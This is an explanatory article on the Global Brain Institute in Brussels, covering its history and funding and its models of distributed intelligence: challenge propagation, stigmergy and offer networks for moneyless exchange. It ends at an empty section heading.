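# The Global Brain Institute in Brussels and its research on distributed intelligence

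## What was the Global Brain Institute, and what became of it?

The Global Brain Institute (GBI) was a small research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), a Dutch-speaking university in Brussels. It opened in January 2012 under Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, who studies how complex systems, living or artificial, regulate themselves through information. The group worked on the idea that people, computers and the links between them are becoming one problem-solving system, a "global brain". Its members wrote a theory of the global brain, built a simulation model and speculated about the economy and politics that might come with it. Most of their joint work dates from 2012 to 2017. The institute is missing from Heylighen's recent biographies, but nobody seems to have announced that it closed.

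In the theory, an *agent* is anything that senses a situation and acts on it, such as a person, an organisation or a computer program. *Distributed intelligence* is the ability to solve problems that arises when many people and machines interact, and it is not located in any one of them. Wikipedia's contributors, for example, together maintain an encyclopedia that none of them could write alone. The *global brain* is the problem-solving network formed by all people and their information technology, seen as a nervous system for society.

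That last definition became more literal over the years. In 2001 Heylighen and colleagues called the global brain a metaphor. In 2011 he defined it as "the emergence of a distributed, planetary intelligence supported by the Internet", which sounds like something still developing. By 2015 the Global Brain Institute was defining it as the self-organising network of all people and the technologies that connect them ("self-organising" means that order arises from the interactions without anyone directing them). By this definition the global brain already exists, because the network does. It is still open to dispute whether the network coordinates people and reduces friction between them, as a nervous system does for the parts of an animal.

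### Older versions of the idea

The British philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in the late nineteenth century that society is an organism because it becomes more complex as it grows and its parts come to depend more on each other. But he did not think society had a brain, because he thought consciousness was spread throughout a society, whereas in an animal it sits in one small part of the body. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a historical review from 2011, Heylighen thinks Spencer fell short here because he had no notion of a global information network. Spencer's view could also be read as anticipating the institute's work, since the institute later tried to model something close to a mind that sits in no single organ.

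Other writers came to the idea through libraries. Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of what is now information science, designed a system of linked documents, and by 1935 he imagined anyone calling up a passage on a personal screen from an armchair. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia with a large staff to keep it current, and expected it to bring world peace. The French palaeontologist and Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had a more mystical version, the *noosphere*, a planetary network of thought in which humanity would reach a kind of shared consciousness. The phrase "global brain" comes from Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, who used it in a 1982 book.

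Heylighen faulted the view of society as an organism for leaving out conflict, the encyclopaedists for trusting too much in planning, and Teilhard's successors for wishful thinking. Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress had suggested that a new level of organisation appears once a system has about ten billion well-connected parts, roughly the number of neurons then estimated in a brain and the number of people who would soon be on Earth. Heylighen called this a coarse analogy and pointed out that the usual estimate for the brain had since risen to 100 billion.

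Heylighen wanted a mechanism, and he took the outline of one from Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist. Turchin used the term *metasystem transition* for the step by which separate units come under a new, higher level of control, as when single cells became multicellular organisms. Biologists regard such steps as rare, because free riders can live off the cooperation of others. In 1995, Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell answered that people who communicate closely tend to conform to the majority, which puts heavy pressure on a lone free rider. Groups with cooperative rules then outcompete groups without them, and the cooperating groups get larger as communication spreads. The argument has a gap at the end, because it relies on competition between groups to select for cooperation, and a group that includes the whole planet has no rivals.

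### A web that learns, and a group to discuss it

None of this gave the Internet a specific function. Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen tried to give it one in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996). They complained that people added links to the web by hand, each knowing only a small part of it, and that the result was a labyrinth. They proposed adjusting links according to use. Each time someone follows a link from page A to page B, that link grows stronger, while links that few people follow weaken. If a user goes from A to B to C, the software also considers a direct link from A to C and a return link from B to A, but shows readers these new links only if they gain enough strength. Although the rule covers only two steps at a time, it can eventually link pages that started any distance apart, provided enough people follow the path between them.

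They tested this on a web of randomly connected words, which gradually became organised by meaning purely through the choices of the people who browsed it. *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996) reports that the words were English nouns and that several thousand people took part. This seems like decent evidence that the rule can recover associations people already share. It is much weaker evidence about the web at large, where popular links aren't necessarily good ones.

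The paper's bolder proposal was that a web of this kind could "think". A query gives some documents a starting activation, in proportion to their estimated relevance. They pass it along their links, and a newly reached document $j$ receives

$$a_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of document $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the strength of the link from $i$ to $j$. The process repeats until a satisfactory answer stands out or the activation fades. Heylighen and Bollen imagined an owner whose dog keeps licking the mirror. A plain keyword search finds nothing unless someone has written about dogs licking mirrors. Spreading activation reaches "animal" from "dog", "glass" from "mirror" and "touching" from "licking", and so can turn up a text about animals that like to touch glass. Small programs would carry the search from computer to computer. Heylighen and Bollen called these programs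 "agents", a narrower use of the word than the institute's later one, which takes in people as well. They offered this part as a design.

Also in 1996, Heylighen met Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician who was developing algorithms for an intelligent system on the scale of the whole network. They founded the Global Brain Group, and Turchin, Russell, Mayer-Kress and most others active in the field joined. The group held its first workshop, limited to 30 people, at the VUB on 3–5 July 2001. The university and the Flemish research fund paid for it. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), the organisers hoped to agree on a general definition and to prepare a large conference in Silicon Valley for the following summer. The closing discussion was to cover whether the group should become an institution.

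The group did not become an institute for another ten years. Heylighen's 2011 review describes it as active through its mailing list and does not mention a Silicon Valley conference. The founders did not quite agree on the goal. In an interview with Heylighen on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel recalled proposing in 2001 that powerful AI systems should purposefully guide the network's intelligence, and finding that Heylighen's view was "largely overlapping yet significantly different".

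### Milner's gift and the institute's aims

Yuri Milner, a Moscow-based investor who had put $200 million into Facebook in 2009, funded the institute. In September 2011 he spoke by video link to a conference in Yalta about the future of the Internet. *The Advent of a Global Intelligence* (Freeland, 2011) reports that he ended by predicting a global brain made of all humans connected to each other and to machines, with an intelligence belonging to no single person or computer. He admitted this was "a bit of a futuristic picture". Heylighen's definition of a global brain is nearly the same. Less than two months later, *The Future Internet as a Global Brain*, Heylighen's notice for a seminar on 4 November, announced that his research group would "soon" launch a Global Brain Institute thanks to Milner's sponsorship. Its references included a transcript of the Yalta talk. It is unclear whether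 Milner got the idea from Brussels or looked for someone who already held it.

The size of the gift is also unclear. The institute's parent body, the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), an interdisciplinary centre that the VUB set up in 1995, mentions a "substantial donation" from the Yuri Milner Foundation but does not say how much it was or how many years it covered. No other public document seems to say either. Without knowing what the institute had to spend, it is hard to say whether its output was large or small.

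The institute set itself four objectives:

- to develop a theory of the global brain that gives a long-term vision of the information society;
- to build a mathematical and simulation model of its dynamics;
- to survey the developments in society and technology that affect it;
- to investigate how these developments bear on measures of "globally intelligent organization", such as education, democracy, freedom, peace and well-being.

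The list comes from *Wiring the global brain* (Peters, 2019), an editorial by the philosopher of education Michael Peters, who liked the project but thought it incomplete on the question of ownership. Undersea cables carry about 99 percent of Internet data, and by the figures Peters cites, the number partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had grown eightfold in five years. He expected whoever owns the cables to govern the Internet. This is a strong objection to the 2001 workshop organisers' claim that no individual, organisation or computer controls the network. Billions of agents can share an ability to solve problems while depending on cables owned by a handful of firms, and none of the four objectives mentions ownership.

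### The people and what they produced

Besides Heylighen, the core of the institute in its first year was David Weinbaum (who also goes by "Weaver"), Viktoras Veitas, Clément Vidal and Evo Busseniers. In 2012 the five wrote a working paper laying out the architecture of a mathematical model of how partly solved problems pass from agent to agent, a process they called challenge propagation. By the summer of 2013 the institute had a running simulation. Heylighen's older research group, Evolution, Complexity and Cognition (ECCO, 2013), announced a seminar whose speaker promised results on how far distributed intelligence had increased as the settings varied.

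The members' own interests ranged more widely. Weinbaum wrote on the theory behind the model and later on what he called open-ended intelligence, the question of how intelligent agents come to be individuals. Vidal mainly studies the origin of the universe and the far future of intelligence. Busseniers coordinated the seminars that ECCO and the institute ran jointly. Cadell Last, who joined a little later, applied the theory to human evolution. He also applied it to the future of governance and religion in a 2014 article, *Global Brain and the Future of Human Society*. Marta Lenartowicz wrote with Heylighen on the global brain as a model of the future information society. Heylighen also worked on offer networks, a proposed system in which software matches what people offer with what they need.

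Social Science Space (2014) reported that Last was crowdfunding his research that year. This may mean that Milner's gift did not cover everyone, or only that Last wanted more than it provided.

The institute's largest public event was a conference in Vienna in June 2015. The Global Brain Institute billed it as its first international conference on the global brain, with keynotes by Heylighen and by Dirk Helbing, a complexity scientist at ETH Zürich. It was one track within a bigger meeting on the information society. BCSSS (2015), a Viennese systems-science centre that helped to run the meeting, counted almost 400 people there, but the number who attended the global brain sessions is not known. The talks on the second day went well beyond the institute's own model. For instance, Global Brain Institute's *Conference Track Programme* (2015) lists Payal Arora on big data and the global South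 and Stefania Milan on big data and politics.

The organisers invited speakers to turn their talks into papers, and a special issue of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* followed in January 2017. Its introduction, *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (Heylighen, 2017), describes contributions on the political, economic and philosophical aspects of the subject. Last's doctoral thesis became a book, *Global Brain Singularity*, in 2020. The book treats the global brain as a future stage of civilisation and places it within a history of the universe.

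CLEA lists ten representative publications on the global brain, four of which predate the institute. Of the other six, three have Heylighen as an author, two are by Last and one is by Weinbaum. They cover theory, forecasting and the matching of offers and needs. No title on the list is about measuring education, democracy or well-being, so the fourth objective seems to have received the least attention.

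### After 2017

Weinbaum was still giving seminars as a member of both ECCO and the institute in June 2016. Heylighen wrote on his home page, *Francis Heylighen*, last changed in June 2018, that he directed ECCO, the institute "and soon" CLEA. A copy of the page from July 2019 repeats that sentence unchanged, so it is evidence about 2018 rather than 2019.

From 2024 the VUB merged CLEA with its Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science, and the enlarged group kept the name CLEA. CLEA's *Latest events* lists Karen François as general director and Heylighen as research director. Heylighen's later university biography mentions that post and ECCO but not the institute. ProSocial World's *Francis Heylighen*, a profile accompanying an essay of his from February 2026, also mentions the post and ECCO but not the institute. His August 2026 paper gives CLEA as his only affiliation.

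Two websites still refer to the institute as if it exists. The World Economic Forum's *Vrije Universiteit Brussel* profile, with a 2026 copyright line, lists it as part of the university. Vidal still mentions an affiliation with it on his personal site, which has been updated at least once since 2023. Both statements are probably out of date, and neither site mentions any recent activity under the institute's name.

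The only documented change is that Heylighen listed the institute among his posts in 2018 but no longer does. The rest is inference. Most likely, the gift ran out and the people who stayed carried on under CLEA's name at some point between 2018 and 2024. The first half of that period seems more probable, because the last joint product dates from January 2017 and by 2022 the John Templeton Foundation, an American charity, was funding a CLEA project on the origins of goal-directedness. The institute was also never very separate from the groups around it. CLEA places it within CLEA, while P2P Foundation's *Global Brain Singularity*, a page on Last's book, places it within ECCO. Its name may therefore have fallen out of use without anyone deciding to close it.

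Several members kept ties to CLEA. Lenartowicz has given a seminar there on education for complexity. Vidal spent 2022–2023 as a visiting researcher at the Berkeley SETI Research Center, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, and has since spoken at CLEA again. What Weinbaum, Veitas and Busseniers did next is harder to trace.

Research on the subject continued, increasingly under Teilhard's older term, "noosphere." Heylighen now uses "global brain" and "noosphere" interchangeably, and he sits on the scientific board of the Human Energy Project, which CLEA's *human energy project* page describes as an effort to make the noosphere visible and study its possible futures. CLEA announced a conference on the noosphere and the global South for 2024, after an earlier one at Berkeley. In June 2026 it held the Noosphere Lab, a one-day public experiment in collective thinking.

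In a seminar in October 2026, Vidal took up the problem of free riders on a larger scale. He described a "planetary cooperation barrier", a deadlock across biology, culture and institutions that keeps the planet from becoming one cooperative system. Heylighen had expected conformity and better communication to bring about much of the integration. Vidal relies more on deliberate design, with limits on sovereignty, changed incentives and enforceable rules. His precedents are the International Monetary Fund and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

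## How can a network solve problems that none of its members can solve alone?

The institute's answer was that a problem can pass from agent to agent, with each dealing with the part it can. In a 2012 working paper, Heylighen followed the problem as it moves through a population of agents, whereas most models of problem-solving follow one agent as it searches among possible solutions. This was the starting point for *challenge propagation*. A *challenge* is a situation that calls for action because it presents a problem to remove or an opportunity to use.

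Heylighen gives an everyday example in *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*. Your friend is lonely, so you introduce him to people you know. They aren't quite the people he hoped to meet, but they introduce him to others, and eventually he may find his soul mate. Nobody planned this series of introductions, and you couldn't have solved his problem alone because you had never met the soul mate.

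### The model step by step

The five core members' working paper from the same year put this idea into numbers. Each agent has a *need vector* $n$, a list of numbers describing the situation it wants. It encounters a *situation vector* $s$, describing the situation it is in. The challenge is the difference:

$$c = s - n$$

A negative entry is a problem, because the agent has too little of something, while a positive entry is an opportunity, because there is more than the agent needs. Since agents have different needs, the same situation can be a problem for one and an opportunity for another.

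The agent multiplies the challenge by a *processing matrix* $M$, which represents its abilities and moves some of the entries towards zero. Its benefit $b$ is the resulting reduction in the size of the challenge:

$$b = \lVert c \rVert - \lVert Mc \rVert$$

A single agent has limited abilities, so it usually captures only some of the potential benefit and passes the rest to other agents along weighted links, which represent social connections. A link gets stronger when both sender and receiver benefit from what passes along it. Links that do harm weaken and eventually disappear.

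The model also separates *rival* from *non-rival* components. An agent uses up a rival component, such as a meal, by benefiting from it, while a non-rival component, such as a recipe, keeps its full value for the next agent.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that all needs are zero, all components are rival, and the size of a challenge is the sum of its entries' absolute values. The challenge is (−4, 0, 2), which has size 6. Agent A can halve the first entry. This leaves (−2, 0, 2), with size 4, so A gains 2. Agent B can cut the first entry by three quarters and halve the third. B then reduces what A left to (−0.5, 0, 1), with size 1.5, and gains 2.5. The chain gains 4.5, compared with 2 for A alone and 4 for B alone.

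The chain beats B by only 0.5, so going straight to B would be better if passing the challenge on carried a penalty larger than that. As long as agents can only shrink entries, adding another agent never makes the result worse. The advantage of many agents over one therefore follows mostly from this assumption, and the interesting question is whether challenges reach the right agents.

The weights of the links determine where A sends its challenges. Suppose A can also send the challenge to agent C, who can improve only the second entry. That entry is already zero, so C gains nothing. Both links start with a weight of 0.5, and each grows by a tenth of the receiver's benefit (a simpler rule than the institute's, but of the same type). After one round, the link to B is 0.75 and the link to C is still 0.5. If A divides its challenges in proportion to these weights, B's share rises from 50% to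 60% without A having to find out what B is good at.

Filling in the vectors would be the hard part in practice. A commenter on Heylighen's 2014 talk noted that describing real challenges formally would take an elaborate system for processing meaning. Another doubted that mathematics could capture people's needs at all. Heylighen answered that the model gives every agent its own needs, mostly variations on a common default. This deals with differences between people but doesn't explain how to measure loneliness on the same scale as hunger.

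An agent in the model may be an organisation, which is itself a network of agents, so the same process should work at every scale. Weinbaum took up this different gap in a conference paper, *A Framework for Scalable Cognition*. *Cognitive Development of the Web* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2015) describes a version of the idea that borrows from the psychologist Bernard Baars's *global workspace* theory of consciousness, in which many processes run in parallel in the brain and compete for attention, and whatever wins becomes available to all of them. Veitas and Weinbaum kept the principle that selection for relevance decides what gets access to the agents' resources, but dropped the single stream of consciousness on which Baars's model converges, because they wanted cognition to stay distributed. Selection for relevance seems like a useful addition, since real agents have little time and have to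 ignore most of the challenges that reach them. But the idea remained a design, and *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2014) had left an implementable architecture to further research.

### What the simulations showed

Busseniers wrote a prototype of the challenge propagation model in the numerical programming environment Matlab and presented it in May 2013. According to ECCO's announcement, the program offered several ways to process challenges, send them and update the network. It also had many adjustable parameters, such as how fast links learn and what percentage of challenges agents send on. Busseniers first varied one parameter at a time to check the group's hypotheses, then explored combinations. The agents' total benefit, which is the model's measure of distributed intelligence, rose.

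I'd be wary of reading much into this rise.

The program strengthens links that produce benefit and then measures benefit, so an increase mainly shows that the learning rule works. That is still somewhat informative, because the rule could have failed, for instance if agents had settled early on mediocre partners. But someone who heard Heylighen present the simulation in 2014 thought it supported "a relatively unproblematic assumption", that coordination brings more benefit, and that judgment seems right. A comparison with the same agents on fixed, random links would show how much the learning adds. Busseniers also examined the shape of the evolved network and which kinds of agents connect to each other. Those findings could be more informative, because the program doesn't directly reward any particular shape.

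The group planned two bigger tests, a simulation with millions of agents and a comparison with data from Twitter, email and Facebook. The comparison would have checked the model against behaviour that its programmers hadn't chosen. Neither test seems to have been finished. In June 2014 Heylighen still described the large simulation as under development. His talk that month also covered a text analysis project, but at least one listener couldn't tell what its hypothesis was. Judging by their titles, none of CLEA's ten representative publications reports either test.

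The closest thing to a successor is Veitas's doctoral thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (2019), which Heylighen supervised. Veitas simulated a decentralised exchange of goods and services and measured how search depends on the size and shape of the network. He ran these experiments on a different system, so they don't replace the two missing tests. Veitas thanked the Yuri Milner Foundation and the SingularityNET Foundation for funding.

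### Spam, and harmful things that people want

The 2014 talk was part of a summer school on web science, and the discussion continued online under the title *Towards a Global Brain* (2014). One participant asked how anyone could know that the network reinforces useful links and rejects useless ones, since spam and false information also spread widely and many agents reinforce them. The participant also asked whether there might be "collective stupidity" as well.

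Heylighen replied that in the model a link grows only if the receiver benefits from what comes through it. People don't benefit from spam, so they come to trust its sender less. This is a good answer for spam, which hardly anyone wants, but it's much less convincing for harmful things that people want.

Suppose someone worried about an illness receives a message about a fake cure, and the message raises their worry entry from −4 to −1. The receiver gains 3, the link to the sender gets stronger, and more messages about fake cures follow. A month later the illness is worse, and the person's health entry has dropped by 5. If both changes belonged to the same challenge, the net effect would be −2 and the link would weaken. But the harm arrives later, as a new challenge, and the rule as Heylighen described it doesn't trace that harm back to the message. The network has then learned to pass on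 harmful messages, even though every link grew for a reason the rule allows.

A rule based only on the two ends of a link also fails to account for harm to other people. A rumour can please everyone who passes it on while ruining the person it is about, who may not be on any of the links involved. Heylighen said that the collective need is "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", but such a rule doesn't maximise that.

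One could repair the model by defining needs as what is good for people in the long run, and by counting the harm each link does to outsiders against it. But agents would then have to know much more than whether they feel better off now, and the original rule is attractive because it requires only that. So Heylighen's reply works if people can quickly tell what is good for them and the effects stay between sender and receiver. Much of what spreads on social media fails at least one of these conditions.

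### Coordination through traces

In challenge propagation, an agent needs a link to someone who can take over the remaining work. Heylighen also studied *stigmergy*, a form of coordination that doesn't require such a link. In stigmergy, the trace left by one action prompts the next action, by the same agent or another. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) recounts that the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the concept in 1959 to explain how insects build together without having a plan or directing one another.

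The process has four main components. An agent performs an *action*, which changes a *medium*, a part of the world that the agents can both perceive and alter. This change is the *trace*. It acts as the *condition* that sets off another action, which leaves a new trace, and so on.

A termite colony can build a structure that no single termite could. Each termite mixes a ball of mud with a scent and drops it almost anywhere. The scent makes other termites more likely to drop their mud in the same place, so the heap grows and becomes more attractive still. Heaps grow into pillars, and the pillars into arches and chambers. Ants find short routes to food in a similar way, by following and renewing scent trails. *Stigmergy*, an essay by Heylighen for general readers, explains that no ant compares the routes, because the trail itself embodies the decision.

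Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II*, distinguishes quantitative from qualitative stigmergy. In quantitative stigmergy, a stronger trace makes the next action more likely, as with a scent trail. Heylighen (2008), in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, gives PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links to them, as a human example. In qualitative stigmergy, the kind of trace determines the kind of action. For example, a Wikipedia article without references prompts someone to add them.

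Stigmergy can also be divided into *marker-based*, where the trace is left only as a signal, like an ant's scent, and *sematectonic*, where the trace is the work itself, like an unfinished article. Traces also differ in how long they last, how many agents can perceive them, and whether they prompt other agents or, like a shopping list, only the agent who left them. *Expert Assessment of Human-Human Stigmergy*, a survey written with military uses in mind, found that people use both marker-based and sematectonic stigmergy, each in quantitative and qualitative forms. It judged civilian applications to be common and fairly mature.

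A trace remains available until someone acts on it, whereas a challenge passed directly depends on its recipient. If you email half of a problem to a colleague who is on holiday, the work stops, but anyone who comes across a half-finished Wikipedia article can continue it, including people you've never heard of. Heylighen used this in 2014 to answer the objection that people, unlike neurons, can leave the network whenever they like. When one contributor drops out, another typically takes over, provided that enough people are willing. The drawback is that nobody in particular is responsible, and a trace has no effect if no suitable person notices it. Everyone also depends on whoever owns and maintains the medium.

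Wikipedia fits the concept less well than termites do. An editor can read the whole article, imagine a finished version and argue for it on a discussion page, which is closer to ordinary planning and conversation. The traces surely help, but they can't fully explain how editors work together.

It is also unclear how much the word "universal" adds. Heylighen applies the definition to chemical reactions as well as insects and websites. An email in an inbox is arguably also a trace in a medium, though only one agent can see it, which would make direct passing a narrow kind of stigmergy. A definition this broad makes stigmergy easy to find everywhere, but it is less useful for predicting when coordination through traces will work better than a manager or a meeting.

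### Does the network have a mind?

*Distributed cognition* is the view that thinking can take place across people, tools and documents, not only inside one head. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it partly by watching navigation teams on US Navy ships. Near land, some sailors took the bearings of landmarks and reported them to another, who drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. The calculation depended on several people, their instruments and the chart. Heylighen calls challenge propagation the common mechanism by which distributed cognition happens across a social system.

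In *Mind outside Brain* (2018), Heylighen and Shima Beigi go much further than Hutchins. Philosophers who defend the "extended mind" argue that a notebook can be part of the memory of someone with Alzheimer's disease. Heylighen and Beigi think this view does not go far enough, because it assumes that the mind starts in the brain and then extends a little beyond it. They see mind as a property of all matter that is even minimally active.

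Their argument starts from reactions, in which a condition X leads to a condition Y. An agent A is something that the reaction needs but doesn't change, like a catalyst in chemistry:

$$A + X \rightarrow A + Y$$

Such an agent has "sensations" in the sense that it reacts differently to different conditions. It has "desires" if its reactions tend to end in the same state from many starting points. Suppose an agent turns E into F and F into G, but leaves G unchanged. If something knocks the situation from G back to F, the agent restores G, as though it wanted G. Heylighen and Beigi take this language from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *intentional stance* treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires. Networks of reactions that maintain themselves form larger agents, with memory and deliberation. In a social network, the agents coordinate through challenge propagation, and the resulting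 cognition isn't in any one brain.

Under this definition, the global brain has a mind in a clear sense, but one so weak that a chemical catalyst has a rudimentary mind too. Anyone who finds that implausible will probably conclude that the definition leaves something out.

The participants in the 2014 discussion thought it had left out feeling. One asked whether a collectivity can have a migraine. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who helped run the summer school, argued that goal-directed behaviour is trivial, since a toy robot can have it, and that having a mind means feeling something. Heylighen agreed that simple goal-directed behaviour is easy to build. But he thought intelligent, intuitive behaviour requires subjective experience, and that a being without it could never pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Language models have since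 passed versions of that test, so either they have subjective experience or the test doesn't require it.

Heylighen also proposed that a network could have feelings, if feeling means being prepared for what may come next and evaluating it as good or bad. His example was research by Bollen, his former student, in which a positive mood on Twitter predicted a rise in the stock market. He interpreted this as the global brain being more willing to take risks when it feels good. A simpler explanation is that many people were in a good mood and bought shares. Another participant replied that such a model can predict behaviour without showing that anyone is having the feelings.

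The objection that seems hardest to answer used one of Heylighen's own claims. He had said that a laptop has no goals of its own and so merely extends its user's mind, as a telescope extends eyesight. The participant asked why the web doesn't also merely extend the minds of its users. Heylighen could reply that the network can solve problems that no user can solve alone. But a navigation team can do that too, and most people would explain its success by the sailors' minds, their tools and a good procedure, without supposing that the team itself has a mind.

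## Could software match offers and needs without money?

Software already matches offers and needs without money for donated kidneys, where everyone offers and needs the same kind of thing. Ben Goertzel and Heylighen envisioned a single system that would match whatever anyone on Earth offers with whatever anyone else needs. Nobody has built one. There are good reasons to doubt that it could replace money, though it might be a useful addition.

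Goertzel called the system an *offer network*. It could arrange direct trades or chains of exchange, with or without money. He was discussing it with the Brussels researchers by March 2014 and published the idea in a 2015 book chapter, *Beyond Money*.

### Trading in loops

Barter between two people usually fails because each has to want what the other has. Suppose A repairs bicycles and wants French lessons, B teaches French and wants childcare, and C offers childcare and wants a bicycle repaired. No two of them can trade. But if A repairs C's bicycle, B teaches A French, and C looks after B's children, all three get what they want.

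Goertzel proposed writing each offer as a rule, regardless of who makes it, so that software could search for such loops. In the version that Heylighen gives, a → b means that someone will provide b on condition of receiving a. The three offers become:

- French lessons → bicycle repair
- bicycle repair → childcare
- childcare → French lessons

Each rule ends with what the next one requires, and the last leads back to the first.

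The example leaves out quantities, which make matching harder. Suppose A wants two lessons for a repair, B wants two hours of childcare for each lesson, and C will give at most three hours for a repair. The loop needs four hours of childcare and has only three. C could pay money for the missing hour. Otherwise, someone has to accept worse terms or the software has to find another loop.

Heylighen concedes that exact matches will be very hard to find without money "to absorb the differences". He would use gifts instead. If enough people offer things unconditionally, someone outside the loop can supply the missing hour. He expects many such gifts because people already volunteer and donate, information costs nothing to copy, and automation should make physical goods very cheap.

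### From a need back to an offer

Heylighen combined Goertzel's idea with challenge propagation by treating an offer as an opportunity and a demand as a problem. The institute's earlier model represented challenges as lists of numbers. The offer network represents the knowledge needed to deal with challenges as *condition-action rules*. The rule a → b means "if a holds, do or produce b", and one of Heylighen's examples is "tiger → flee".

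Each rule has a strength between 0 and 1, where 1 means its conclusion is certain. When rules compete, the program uses the strongest. When they act together, each contributes in proportion to its strength. Rules that succeed become stronger. A demand is written as a *query*, ? → b, which means "what would it take to get b?" The strength of a query represents how important the demand is compared with others.

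Heylighen's main example is a party whose host wants live piano music. In a simplified form, the network knows two rules:

1. pianist + piano at the party → live piano music
2. piano at someone's home + truck + helper → piano at the party

*Backward chaining* starts from the demand. The program looks for a rule that ends in live piano music and finds rule 1. A pianist is available, but there is no piano at the party, so it looks for a rule that ends in a piano at the party and finds rule 2. If guests have offered a piano, a truck and some help with lifting, the search ends.

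*Forward chaining* starts from an offer, such as a truck offered with no particular use in mind. Rule 2 combines the truck with the piano and the helper to get the piano to the party, and rule 1 adds the pianist to produce music, which the host wants. Forward chaining can find uses for things nobody asked for, so Heylighen would apply it to waste, such as grape seeds left over from winemaking, which can be made into cooking oil.

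Some requirements are strict, such as having a piano, while others are a matter of degree, such as how well the pianist plays and how far away they live. The program would rank the pianists on these softer criteria and ask each in turn, mentioning the free food and the friends who will be there.

This is a favourable case for a moneyless system, because guests often enjoy helping at a party. It also assumes that the software interprets everyone's offers and requests correctly. Heylighen thinks a universal network would need an *ontology*, a formal system of categories, covering anything that anyone might offer or request. He compares the network to TCP/IP, the protocol that joined separate computer networks into the Internet. But TCP/IP can deliver a message without interpreting it, while an offer network has to accept an upright piano and reject a toy one. Language models have made this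 much easier than it was in 2016, though people can still disagree about what counts as good enough.

### Choosing between loops

Finding one loop is fairly easy, but finding the best set of loops is much harder because they compete for the same people. Suppose D also teaches French and wants a bicycle repaired. A and D can trade directly, but then B and C get nothing. A program that accepts the first trade it finds may serve two people when it could have served three. With 1,000 people there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 332 million possible loops of three, although most won't suit the people involved.

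Kidney exchange is the best-studied case. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another such patient, or join a longer loop. David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2007 that finding the largest set of swaps is NP-hard if the maximum loop length is three or more, which means no known method is fast on every large case. Fast methods exist if only pairs may swap, or if loops can be any length.

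Allowing loops of any length isn't practical. Hospitals cap the length of kidney exchange loops because they perform all the operations in a loop at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. People could also back out of loops in an offer network. If each person independently keeps a promise 95% of the time, a loop of three succeeds 86% of the time and a loop of twenty only 36%.

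NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Abraham, Blum and Sandholm's own algorithm could handle simulated pools of 10,000 patients. But kidney exchange is simpler than an economy because each patient needs one kidney, each donor gives one, and doctors can test whether they match. Even the rule for moving a piano needs three different things at once.

Another option is to divide the work between people and software. *Barter Machine* (Özturan, 2020) presents a barter exchange for digital tokens on the Ethereum blockchain. A crowd of participants operates the exchange, and a program on the blockchain verifies proposed solutions. This makes sense because checking a set of trades is much easier than finding one.

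Goertzel was willing to accept approximate answers, and he sketched two methods for finding them in a mailing-list discussion that Monson (2014) forwarded to other lists as *Fwd: Beyond Money?*. One method improves candidate plans by imitating evolution. A plan scores zero if it makes anyone do something they are unwilling to do. Otherwise, its score is the sum of the weights that people attach to what they would give and receive. The other method runs many simulations of the members trading with each other and recommends the trades from the highest-scoring run. Goertzel preferred the simulations because they seemed easier to tune, and he expected both methods to need a lot of computing.

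Both methods add up everyone's preferences into a single number, which is awkward for a proposal partly motivated by the complaint that money reduces many kinds of value to one dimension.

### Trades that can continue

Heylighen treated the idea more formally in *The offer network protocol* (2016), which appeared in print in 2017. The protocol defines agents, offers, needs and the network of rules, or "reactions", connecting them. Its agents include people, machines and natural agents. Matching algorithms search for self-sustaining subnetworks, in which the reactions together produce everything they consume.

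The mathematics comes from chemical organization theory, which was developed for networks of chemical reactions. *Chemical Organization Theory as a General Modeling Framework for Self-Sustaining Systems* (Heylighen, Beigi and Veloz, 2024) describes two conditions. A subnetwork has *closure* if its reactions add no new resources, and *self-maintenance* if it loses no existing ones.

The loop of A, B and C meets both conditions. Now suppose that E joins, wanting childcare and offering gardening. Let $v_A$ be the rate at which A trades, and so on, with every trade exchanging one unit for one unit. None of the three original resources may run down, so:

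$$v_A - v_C \ge 0 \quad \text{(repairs)}$$
$$v_B - v_A \ge 0 \quad \text{(lessons)}$$
$$v_C - v_B - v_E \ge 0 \quad \text{(childcare)}$$

Adding the three lines gives $-v_E \ge 0$, so E can't trade without something eventually running out. If F joins, wanting gardening and offering childcare, E and F can trade with each other and the whole network sustains itself.

This test is useful because it separates a lucky one-off trade from an arrangement that can go on indefinitely. It doesn't test whether the arrangement is fair. Before F arrived, for example, the network sustained itself only by leaving E out.

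Heylighen also thinks the theory shows that full recycling is achievable, which seems too strong. The theory can show whether a given set of reactions maintains itself, but not that affordable reactions exist to turn every kind of waste into something people want.

The protocol paper sets out a roadmap for connecting the network step by step with machine-readable web data, ontologies, Internet-connected devices, reputation and recommendation systems, reinforcement learning and models of ecosystems. The roadmap also includes governance through legal constraints and "nudging", or steering people's choices without forcing them. The system would therefore need more than matching, and someone would have to decide what the constraints are.

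Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) later used the theory in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* to study how goal-directed systems could arise from chemical reactions.

### What the network was supposed to improve

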